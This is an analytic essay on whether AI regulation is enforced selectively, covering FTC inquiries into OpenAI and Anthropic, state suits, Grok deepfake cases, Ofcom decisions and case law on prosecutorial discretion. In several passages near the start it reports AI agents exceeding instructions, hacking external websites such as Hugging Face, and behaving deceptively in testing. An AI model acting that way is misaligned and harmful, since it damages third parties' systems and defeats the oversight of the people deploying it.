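# Selective Enforcement and the Legitimacy of AI Regulation

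## How AI rules are enforced and why fairness is in question

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators but not to comparable ones, for reasons not found in the rule. Accusations of selective enforcement now arise in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), where a few agencies apply old consumer law and new safety law to companies of very different sizes. If officials seem to choose their targets unfairly, companies may comply less and voters may lose faith in further rules.

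Two American cases show why the fairness of enforcement is in question. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and antitrust agency, announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check it. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, and in January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a final order requiring it to pay $193,000. On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, after a run of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites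 or behaved deceptively in testing. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The DoNotPay case and the inquiry into the two laboratories cannot show whether regulators favor the powerful, because the conduct differed and the cases stood at different stages. A claim of selective enforcement needs a comparator, meaning a similarly placed violator who was treated differently, and DoNotPay is a poor one for OpenAI. The facts can be read as leniency toward the powerful, since DoNotPay, a small firm, paid for exaggerated advertising within about four months of the public complaint, while the two laboratories, whose systems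 had broken into other people's computers, had so far only had to answer questions. The same facts also support the opposite complaint, since DoNotPay settled for a modest sum and admitted nothing, while the laboratories faced an inquiry with no visible limit.

### Who enforces what

The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency can investigate almost any business of any size, apart from banks, some other lenders and common carriers. Section 5 has no provisions specific to AI, so FTC lawyers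 have to fit AI harms to these two definitions. A laboratory whose model breaks into a stranger's server has not obviously deceived a customer, which may be why the October demands covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents.

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without waiting for the federal government. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance provisions, which address interference with rights that a community shares. A group of other attorneys general had sued OpenAI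 a month earlier over the safety of its chatbot.

Three states have also passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California passed the first, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Under SB 53, companies write their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the claims (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

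The Illinois law shows most clearly how such a statute works in practice. It applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers must also undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028 at the earliest. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same structure as New York's. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so if that office ignores a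 violation, injured parties cannot sue under the act themselves.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most of the Act's other duties. The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

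### The stages of a case and the choices at each

A case passes through detection, investigation, charge, settlement or trial, and sanction. Officials can choose how to act at each stage, a power lawyers call enforcement discretion. Enforcement can become uneven at any stage, often without anyone intending it.

Enforcement starts with detecting violations, which is much easier for some rules than for others. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, separates duties that an outsider can check easily, such as submitting a model for review before release, from duties that are hard to observe, such as keeping internal safety practices in line with public promises. For duties that are hard to observe, enforcers rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and still miss violations. They also rely on companies to disclose their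 own failures. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion itself, and other AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked external sites. But developers have a reason to stay silent, since publishing a failure gives enforcers grounds for a case, while silence may keep the developer out of the record altogether. California's complaint, which is based partly on undisclosed failures, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

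Once officials suspect a violation, they decide whom to investigate and how hard. In consumer cases, the FTC uses a civil investigative demand, which the press usually calls a subpoena, to compel documents, testimony and written answers. The recipient may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. These investigations are generally secret, although the agency may confirm one when it judges that the public interest calls for it or when the target has already disclosed it. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation that the inquiry also covered other AI companies, which it did not name. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the inquiry to the summer.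 So a firm that looks exempt may be under investigation, and researchers cannot count the firms that officials quietly cleared or spared.

The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law to bring a charge, and it may still decline to. It also chooses between its own administrative process and a federal court. State officials have similar discretion in choosing among statutes. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), California sued OpenAI about two months after announcing its investigation, and said when it served its subpoena on 30 September that it was still monitoring the wider industry's compliance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit appeared to single the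 company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

A company that settles with the FTC signs a consent agreement, admits no liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The Commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before making the order final. Most of what the public learns about a settled case comes from the terms. A company that fights goes before an administrative law judge, then to the full Commission on appeal, and then to a federal court of appeals. The commissioners who voted to issue the complaint may therefore also hear the appeal. A start-up with a few months' cash has strong reasons to settle early. A large company can afford to litigate but may also pay to avoid years of headlines, so it is not obvious in advance which of them gets the better bargain.

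The sanction depends on the legal route as much as on the harm. Under Section 5, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing FTC order, violates a formal trade rule, or knowingly does something the Commission has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Two companies can therefore face different consequences for the same conduct because one is already under an order, a distinction the law itself makes.

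State law also leaves discretion over how to count violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000 per entity. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per entity.

Percentage-based fines do not remove the problem either. In the EU, the maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a maximum equal to three-quarters of its annual turnover, compared with 3 per cent for a very large provider. The actual burden in a particular case depends on the sum the Commission chooses within these limits.

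### Which way the unevenness might run

People who worry about selective enforcement often assume that regulators are lenient with large companies, and there are plausible reasons to think so. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators, who then favor the industry's interests over the public's. Large companies can also outspend an agency on lawyers.

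Yet the same primer gives reasons to expect the reverse. A concentrated industry is easier to police because there are fewer companies to watch and their reputations make enforcement more effective. Publicity also matters for deterrence, meaning compliance that comes from fear of being caught and punished. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity, and suggest that highly publicised actions may therefore have benefits beyond their direct effect on the defendant. An enforcer who accepts this will prefer famous defendants. Small actors (start-ups, individuals, developers who publish open models) may then escape enforcement because nobody is looking at them. Where entry is cheap, rules that bind only the established companies can push activity toward less scrupulous providers.

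Enforcement can also be uneven among the large companies themselves, as OpenAI alleges of California. In such cases, people tend to suspect political motives. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, and a company that has quarrelled with the administration could see an investigation as retaliatory enforcement, begun to punish its speech or politics. These patterns can occur together. For example, an agency could treat two laboratories severely and a third leniently while overlooking a thousand small developers.

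Not every difference in treatment is suspect. Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue because the legislature wrote the law that way. That threshold may be unwise or unfair, but an attorney general who applies it as written is not enforcing selectively.

### The four-step argument

The worry about legitimacy joins several claims that are separate and can fail separately. Legitimacy here means people's belief that an authority has the right to make rules and ought to be obeyed, which is a different matter from whether it really has that right. Set out in order, the argument runs:

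1. Enforcement of AI rules is uneven: officials treat comparable violators differently for reasons the rules do not supply.
2. Companies and the public see this unevenness as favouritism.
3. The perception of favouritism lowers the legitimacy of the regulators and their rules.
4. Lower legitimacy reduces compliance with existing rules, or public support for new ones.

Evidence of uneven enforcement would be cases in which similar conduct, under the same law and at about the same time, led to different outcomes that neither the seriousness of the harm nor the strength of the proof explains. The California suit shows how hard this standard is to meet. Other laboratories have disclosed incidents of the same general type, so they could serve as comparisons. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and if the others did not, there is a legal reason to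 treat OpenAI differently. Later suits against other laboratories would further weaken the claim that enforcement is uneven.

People can see favouritism where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Surveys could find that people who know the enforcement record attribute it to influence or politics. They could equally find that most people have never heard of the cases, or that they think the agency went after the worst offender. A false impression of favouritism would damage the legitimacy of AI regulation as much as a true one, and real favouritism that nobody noticed might do no damage, at least for a time.

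It is hard to show that perceived favouritism reduces legitimacy, because people who already distrust government will see favouritism in almost any set of cases. A simple correlation between perceived favouritism and low legitimacy would therefore prove little. Experiments that vary only how evenly rules are enforced, or surveys that follow the same people over time, would be better evidence. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how authorities reach decisions, offers some of this evidence, though much of it concerns the police and the courts.

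The last claim needs the most care because it covers two outcomes, compliance and public support. Compliance is the behavior of regulated companies, and it shows up in audits, incident reports and court records. For the frontier laws, it concerns only a small group of developers with legal departments. Public support is the opinion of millions of people outside those companies, and it shows up in polls and votes.

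Deterrence is the main rival explanation for compliance. A small developer that sees officials pursue only famous companies may ignore a rule because it expects never to be caught, even if it considers the regulator legitimate. A large developer may distrust the regulator but comply strictly for fear of a fine. To support the argument that legitimacy affects compliance, a study would have to show that compliance falls with legitimacy while the risk of punishment stays the same.

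Perceived unfairness in enforcement could either raise or lower public support for AI regulation. A voter who thinks the FTC plays favourites may conclude that new AI rules would only give officials another weapon. Another may conclude from the same cases that large companies are escaping enforcement, and demand stricter laws that leave officials less discretion. Industry support for regulation is also open to different interpretations. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. That will reassure citizens who are inclined to trust the process, but it will strengthen the suspicions of those who think the industry has captured its regulators.

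## What counts as selective enforcement

A charge of selective enforcement can fail because the two parties were subject to different rules, because they broke the same rule in ways too different to compare, or because officials treated them differently for a reason the rule itself provides. In each case the difference in treatment may still be unwise or unjust, but it is not selective enforcement, and the complaint often belongs with the legislature that wrote the rule.

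Most disputes are about why an official treated violators differently, because few rules list the grounds on which an official may spare a violator. It helps to consider a rule's purpose as well as its text. An official enforcing a ban on harmful products can go after the seller who hurt the most people, even if no clause tells her to, because the ban exists to prevent harm. She can also consider the strength of the evidence and the seller's willingness to repair the damage, but not the seller's friendship with a minister. Selective enforcement doesn't require malice. An official who pursues only the companies she happens to have read about is also choosing for a reason outside the rule.

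Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has treated two companies with the same legal duty differently, for a reason that comes from the rule itself. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to keep children out with effective age checks. In November 2025, Ofcom announced a £50,000 fine against Itai Tech Ltd, which ran Undress.cc, a site that uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images (Ofcom, 2025). Ofcom closed a case against Trendio Ltd, which ran 11 adult sites, without a penalty because Trendio, unlike Itai Tech, had taken steps in good faith to comply before the deadline.

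### Practices that look like selective enforcement

Tiered rules, such as the Illinois audit requirement, are the easiest to distinguish from selective enforcement, because there is no common rule to enforce unevenly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms that the European Commission designates as very large must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission has added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group, bringing the number of designated companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The provider of a small chatbot with the same flaws as ChatGPT does not have this duty, so it cannot breach it. The thresholds in California's frontier law work the same way.

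Risk-based priorities are harder to distinguish from selective enforcement, since the rule binds everybody and the enforcer pursues some violators first. In the programme that caught Undress.cc, Ofcom also opened investigations into five companies running 20 pornography sites. It said it chose them by risk of harm, with particular attention to user numbers and to sites whose traffic had jumped since the age-check duty began. Traffic is a reasonable proxy for the number of children exposed, so this ordering follows from the purpose of the rule. This justification would fail if Ofcom passed over a site with equal traffic and could give no reason.

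Limited staff can explain why an office with time for only twenty cases lets some violators go free, but not why it lets these particular ones go. The nearest AI example is Ofcom's investigation of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Ofcom began by examining X's duties on both illegal content and the protection of children. In October 2026 it set the children's duties aside for the time being so that the case could progress "in a timely and efficient way", according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Regulators often narrow a case to finish it sooner. If they did so only for companies able to overwhelm them with documents, they would be favouring those companies rather than just rationing staff time.

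Test cases treat violators differently by design, because somebody has to be the first defendant under an untried legal theory while the others go unsued. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 websites that offered to "undress" photographs of women and girls. His office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) called the lawsuit the first of its kind. The owners could fairly say that nobody had sued their competitors. The need for a first case explains that difference, but the explanation weakens with time, and a test case that no enforcer ever follows up begins to look like a case against an unlucky few.

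Retaliatory enforcement wrongs its target even if no other company broke the rule. The Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November 2026. If emails showed that they had chosen the companies because of Musk's politics, the suits would be retaliatory even if every allegation in them were true. The suits would also be selective if the same officials had knowingly spared another company that did the same thing. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports no evidence of such a motive.

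### Counts, rates and expected fines

Even when everyone agrees on what the rule is and who broke it, the same enforcement record can look biased in opposite directions. Suppose 10,000 small firms and 10 large firms all break one rule. Officials pursue 20 of the small firms and two of the large ones, fining the small firms $200,000 each and the large firms $1 million each. The breach had earned each small firm $100,000 and each large firm $50 million.

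| Measure | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that broke the rule | 10,000 | 10 |
| Firms pursued | 20 | 2 |
| Share of violators pursued | 0.2% | 20% |
| Fine as a share of the gain, if pursued | 200% | 2% |
| Expected fine per violator | $400 | $200,000 |
| Expected fine as a share of the gain | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Officials acted against 20 of the 10,000 small firms that broke the rules and 2 of the 10 large ones. The count is ten times higher for small firms, which shows where the office spent its effort and is roughly what a newspaper reader sees. But a large violator's risk of enforcement was a hundred times higher, at 20 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent for a small one.

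The fine as a share of the gain measures how severe the punishment is for firms that are fined. A small firm that officials pursue pays twice what it gained and loses $100,000 overall, while a large one pays 2 per cent of its gain and keeps $49 million. A small-business owner who knew only this figure would probably conclude that the system favours big firms.

The expected fine is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. For a small firm it is 0.2 per cent of $200,000, or $400. For a large firm it is 20 per cent of $1 million, or $200,000. Each is 0.4 per cent of the firm's gain. This percentage measures the incentive for a firm that knows the odds and is deciding whether to break the rule. By this measure, officials have treated the two groups identically.

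Incentives can be equal across firms and still fail to deter violations. A firm that cares only about money will break this rule whatever its size, because it expects to lose only $4 for every $1,000 it gains. To remove the expected profit at the same odds of enforcement, officials would have to fine a small firm $50 million and a large firm $250 million. The calculation also gives little weight to a small chance of ruin, which is more reasonable for a company with large reserves than for a start-up that one fine could close.

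Whether these figures show favouritism depends on how an even-handed office would have chosen its cases. If it had picked 22 violators at random from the 10,010, there would have been about a 98% chance of picking no large firm, so two large defendants look like a campaign against big companies. But the small firms together gained $1 billion and the large ones $500 million, so an office that divided its cases by the money at stake would have brought about seven against large firms, and by that standard two looks lenient.

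The definition of selective enforcement applies most naturally within each group, where the violators resemble one another. Officials pursued two of the ten large firms that broke the rule and did not contact the other eight. The rule gives a reason for this difference if the two firms had hidden evidence, but not if they had publicly criticised the regulator. Telling which was the case requires the facts of the ten cases, which the table's totals and averages cannot show.

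### "Undressing" sites and Grok

AI tools that make sexualised images of real people without their consent come from both small and large operators, which makes them a good test of the definition. The small ones are dedicated sites with obscure owners. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole trade was worth at most $36 million a year. Grok, which is built into the social network X, comes from a large operator. Its developer, xAI, has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

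The 16 sites in San Francisco's suit had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and some let users make images of children. The city relied on state and federal laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. It asked the court to remove the sites, bar the owners from such business and impose penalties. The city took until March 2025 to identify many of the owners. On 30 May 2025 the court issued the first judgment, approving a settlement with Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

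In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) that by February 2026 two defendants had settled and 11 of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. He said his office expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three more companies. It was still trying to deliver court papers to one other defendant.

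Itai Tech's British case moved faster. Ofcom opened it on 9 May 2025 and imposed the fine on 20 November, plus £5,000 because the company had ignored a legal demand for information. Itai Tech paid and blocked visitors from the UK, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, according to its *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). A company of the same name is among San Francisco's defendants. In New York, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domains of 12 sites that sold AI-generated pornography depicting about 1,200 real people. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reported on the day of the announcement, 14 September 2026, that prosecutors had charged no one. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026), in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, said its investigations were continuing.

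According to Virginia's complaint, all Grok users gained the ability to generate and edit images in December 2025, and by January they were posting large numbers of sexualised pictures of women, and some that appeared to show children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Officials responded within weeks. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that Bonta, California's attorney general, announced one into xAI on 14 January. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

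Formal penalties have been slower. The European Commission's investigation under the DSA was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Ofcom's case was still open at its October update, with no provisional finding against X. Virginia and Oregon went to court in November, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. At that rate, the penalty for 40 violations would equal Briver's settlement. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In June, however, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit deepfakes still on the Grok platform.

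These histories seem to support the complaint that regulators punish small firms but only question large ones. The comparison is a serious one because the images are of the same kind and harm their subjects in the same way. California's letter to xAI also cited the Unfair Competition Law, which San Francisco had used against the sites. Both businesses sold the capability, since the sites charged for nude images and xAI advertised a "spicy mode". After the outcry, xAI limited Grok's image-making to paying users, a change that Virginia says merely made the abuse profitable.

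The cases also differ in the services' purposes, the laws available and the officials involved. The sites existed to undress people, and one promoted itself as a substitute for taking a woman on dates, whereas Grok is a general chatbot. A court can shut down an undressing site without taking anything lawful from its users. According to the Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), one law behind Bonta's letter, on deepfake pornography, had taken effect only two weeks earlier, so San Francisco could not have used it in 2024. A city attorney sued the sites and a state attorney general wrote to xAI, so the contrast between a lawsuit and a letter does not show that any single official favoured the larger firm.

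Chiu has also acted against large companies. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reported that his office sent letters to Apple and Google in July 2026 demanding that they remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. He sued the small operators and sent Apple and Google letters, but the two were distributing other companies' tools, and a letter is a common first step against a distributor.

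The British cases are more comparable because one regulator handled both under one statute, though they involved different duties. Ofcom punished Itai Tech for missing age checks, which an outsider can verify by visiting the site. The main question about X is whether it properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, which requires judgment and a great deal of internal evidence. Ofcom also decided on 3 February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Parliament set that limit, so a regulator that follows it is not enforcing the law selectively.

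Two of Ofcom's age-check cases are easier to compare. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain conditions, reach pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom set the matter aside without making a finding. Itai Tech also reacted quickly, blocking British visitors shortly after its case opened, but Ofcom still fined it, though it considered the block when setting the amount. A critic could reasonably say that Ofcom favoured a large platform over an obscure company. But X had age checks with a gap in them, whereas Itai Tech had no effective checks and also withheld information. Ofcom's decision to close the Trendio case also suggests that it was responding to conduct rather than size, since Trendio is not a large company and still received leniency for its good faith.

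The lack of a British fine against X does not in itself suggest special treatment either. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a law firm's summary from January 2026, counted more than 90 platforms under investigation since the Act came into force and only six fines, so most of Ofcom's targets, large or small, had not paid anything at that point.

Large comparators are similarly hard to find. Virginia argues that most major AI developers built their products so that they could not make sexualised images. If that is right, Grok's big rivals did not break the rule, and officials who left them alone were not selective. The comparison group also depends on whether a general tool that can undress people is classed with sites built to do so. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, counts Grok as a nudify app and cites $3.9 billion in combined revenue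 for Apple and Google from such apps, about a hundred times Mantzarlis's annual estimate for the trade. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much the classification matters. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, may eventually subject both kinds of business to the same rule.

### The comparator problem

All these comparisons use violators who had already been found. An undetected violation leaves no complaint or file, so the comparators that would best prove bias often can't be identified. Bragg traced all 12 of Manhattan's seizures to a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself, and acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. San Francisco's investigation began when two of Chiu's lawyers read an article about teenage victims. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine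 which website made a given image, so even a victim who complains can seldom identify the violator. Sherman describes a *Wired* investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that can produce deepfakes.

The chance that officials pursue a violator is the chance that they detect it multiplied by the chance that they act once they have detected it. In the invented example, suppose that the office knew about all 10 large violators but only 40 of the 10,000 small ones. It then acted against 2 of the 10 large firms it knew about (20 per cent) and 20 of the 40 small ones (50 per cent). Once officials had detected a violation, they were two and a half times as likely to pursue a small firm as a large one, even though large violators were a hundred times as likely to be pursued overall. A researcher who could see only the 22 cases could not calculate either ratio.

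The hidden total of small firms that broke the rule can reverse the conclusion. If 10,000 did, 20 cases is a rate of 0.2 per cent. If only 100 did, the rate is 20 per cent, the same as for the large firms, and if only 50 did, it is 40 per cent. The same cases and fines would support a charge of bias against large firms in the first scenario, no charge in the second, and a charge of bias against small firms in the third.

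Violations by large companies can also be easier to detect than those by small ones. Grok's images appeared on a public network, where reporters and researchers could collect them, and Bonta's office cited an analysis of 20,000 images that xAI's tool had made between Christmas and New Year. An undressing site delivers each picture privately to a paying customer. A lopsided enforcement record could therefore result from differences in how visible the evidence is. But officials also decide where to look, and an office that never searches for a certain kind of violator can produce a biased record even if it treats every case it opens fairly.

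To get past this problem, researchers need information from outside the enforcement record. Random inspection is the most direct source, because it finds violators whether or not anyone has complained. Ofcom has used part of this method. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced in February 2026 that its researchers would audit X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Auditing one famous platform doesn't show how often others break the rules, but applying the same procedure to a random sample of image tools, large and small, would supply the missing total.

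A researcher can also compare only the violators that an office demonstrably knew about, as with Itai Tech and Trendio. This removes differences in detection, but it misses any bias in where officials chose to look, and it works only if the office publishes the cases it dropped. American courts expect defendants who allege selective prosecution to produce such comparators, although the evidence is often in the prosecutor's files. Ofcom, which fined Itai Tech, mentioned Trendio in a footnote to a press release. Without that footnote, nobody outside the regulator and the two companies could have made the comparison.

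## Enforcement discretion and its legal limits

Judges in most countries let officials charge one violator and not another, within limits that few defendants can show were exceeded. No agency can act against everyone who breaks its rules, so officials have to choose whom to pursue, and judges doubt that they would choose better themselves.

A shortage of staff is the most obvious reason agencies choose which cases to bring, but vague rules would force even an agency with unlimited lawyers to choose. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and an official who read it literally could find a misleading claim on the website of almost any company that sells AI, so someone has to decide which exaggerations justify a case. Proof is also uncertain. An official may feel sure that a company lied about its safety tests but have only one former employee's word for it. If she sues and loses, her office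 will have spent a year on a case that set a precedent later offenders can use in their defense.

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, accepted that officials need some discretion but objected that they held far more than their work required and used much of it out of public view. He argued that the power to be lenient is also the power to discriminate, because an official who may let one offender go may still pursue the next.

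Davis wanted to confine, structure and check this power. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, chiefly by having agencies write rules as soon as they know enough to do so. Structuring it means controlling how officials choose within those limits, through open policies, stated reasons and precedents that they must follow or justify departing from. Checking it means having a superior, an ombudsman or a judge review the choice. The Illinois attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under that state's frontier AI law, could do all three without new legislation. The office could commit to pursuing every late report of a serious incident, publish the factors that guide its other choices, and have a second lawyer review each decision to drop a case.

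### Where prosecutors must prosecute

Common-law countries such as the United States give prosecutors wide latitude over whether to bring charges. Many civil-law countries start from the legality principle, which requires prosecutors, at least on paper, to bring a charge whenever the evidence supports one. Italy's constitution imposes this duty. Davis cited West Germany, which had a similar rule, as evidence that American prosecutors did not need all the discretion they had.

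Other civil-law countries, including France and the Netherlands, follow the opportunity principle, which lets prosecutors drop a case they could prove. Dutch prosecutors may drop a case for lack of evidence, to save capacity for serious crimes, or on condition that the suspect commits no further offence. Dutch law also provides the kind of check Davis wanted, since a person with a direct interest in the case can complain to a court, which can order the prosecution to go ahead.

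Officials still have discretion where prosecution is mandatory, but they exercise it in other ways. Germany allows exceptions for minor offences, and an overloaded office can effectively drop a case by never getting to it. The duty to prosecute also applies only to crimes, and German authorities keep discretion over regulatory offences, which account for many fines on companies. An official would therefore usually be able to choose whether to pursue a company that broke an AI rule, even in a country with mandatory prosecution.

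### Firms whose competitors went free

In two U.S. cases that long predate AI, companies objected that the FTC was stopping them while their rivals carried on. The FTC had found that Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff & Co. were charging competing customers different prices in breach of antitrust law, and ordered both to stop. Moog asked a court to suspend the order against it, saying it would lose heavily if its competitors could keep their pricing. Niehoff told the Commission that it would have to go out of business. One federal appeals court refused Moog's request, and another postponed Niehoff's order indefinitely.

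In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Commission against both firms. It reasoned that the timing of orders depends on facts that the Commission knows but judges do not: which firms compete, whether rivals are doing the same thing, what harm a delay would cause, and what the Commission's budget allows. A court should overturn the Commission's decision only for "a patent abuse of discretion". A firm must also raise its complaint with the Commission first, which Moog had not done.

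The FTC ordered Universal-Rundle, a maker of plumbing fixtures, to stop discriminating between competing customers because it gave discounts averaging about 10 per cent to those who bought by the truckload. The firm had said nothing about its competitors in the four years the complaint was pending. A month after the order, it produced documents tending to show that its main rivals gave truckload discounts of about 18 per cent. Excluding its sales to Sears, Universal-Rundle had 5.75 per cent of the market, while the largest company had 32 per cent. The leading firms had reported profits, while Universal-Rundle had lost money for three years in a row.

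The appeals court was persuaded that the FTC was sacrificing one of the industry's smallest firms and that "the giants in the field would be the real benefactors". It told the Commission to investigate the whole industry.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967) because the firm had shown that its rivals gave truckload discounts, but not that those discounts did the same damage as its own. Truckload discounts were not illegal in themselves. Universal-Rundle's were illegal because some of its customers could not afford a truckload and were competing with customers who could. The justices also called the firm's forecast of ruin, which came from its own marketing vice president, unsupported speculation.

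They went further, saying that even proof that every competitor was breaking the law in the same way, and that the order would cause real financial injury, would not necessarily have obliged the FTC to hold back. The one limit they named was that the Commission lacks "unbridled power" to start proceedings that will "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry". Few firms can meet that standard, because they have to show both that the Commission had no good reason for choosing them and that the proceedings would destroy them.

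### Decisions to do nothing

Those companies wanted the agency to leave them alone until it had dealt with the others, but some challengers want a court to make an agency act. Death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act over the drugs those states used for lethal injections. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical use, not for executions, and the prisoners feared that untrained staff would cause them painful deaths. The agency refused, saying that it doubted its jurisdiction and that in any event it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. A divided appeals court ordered it to act.

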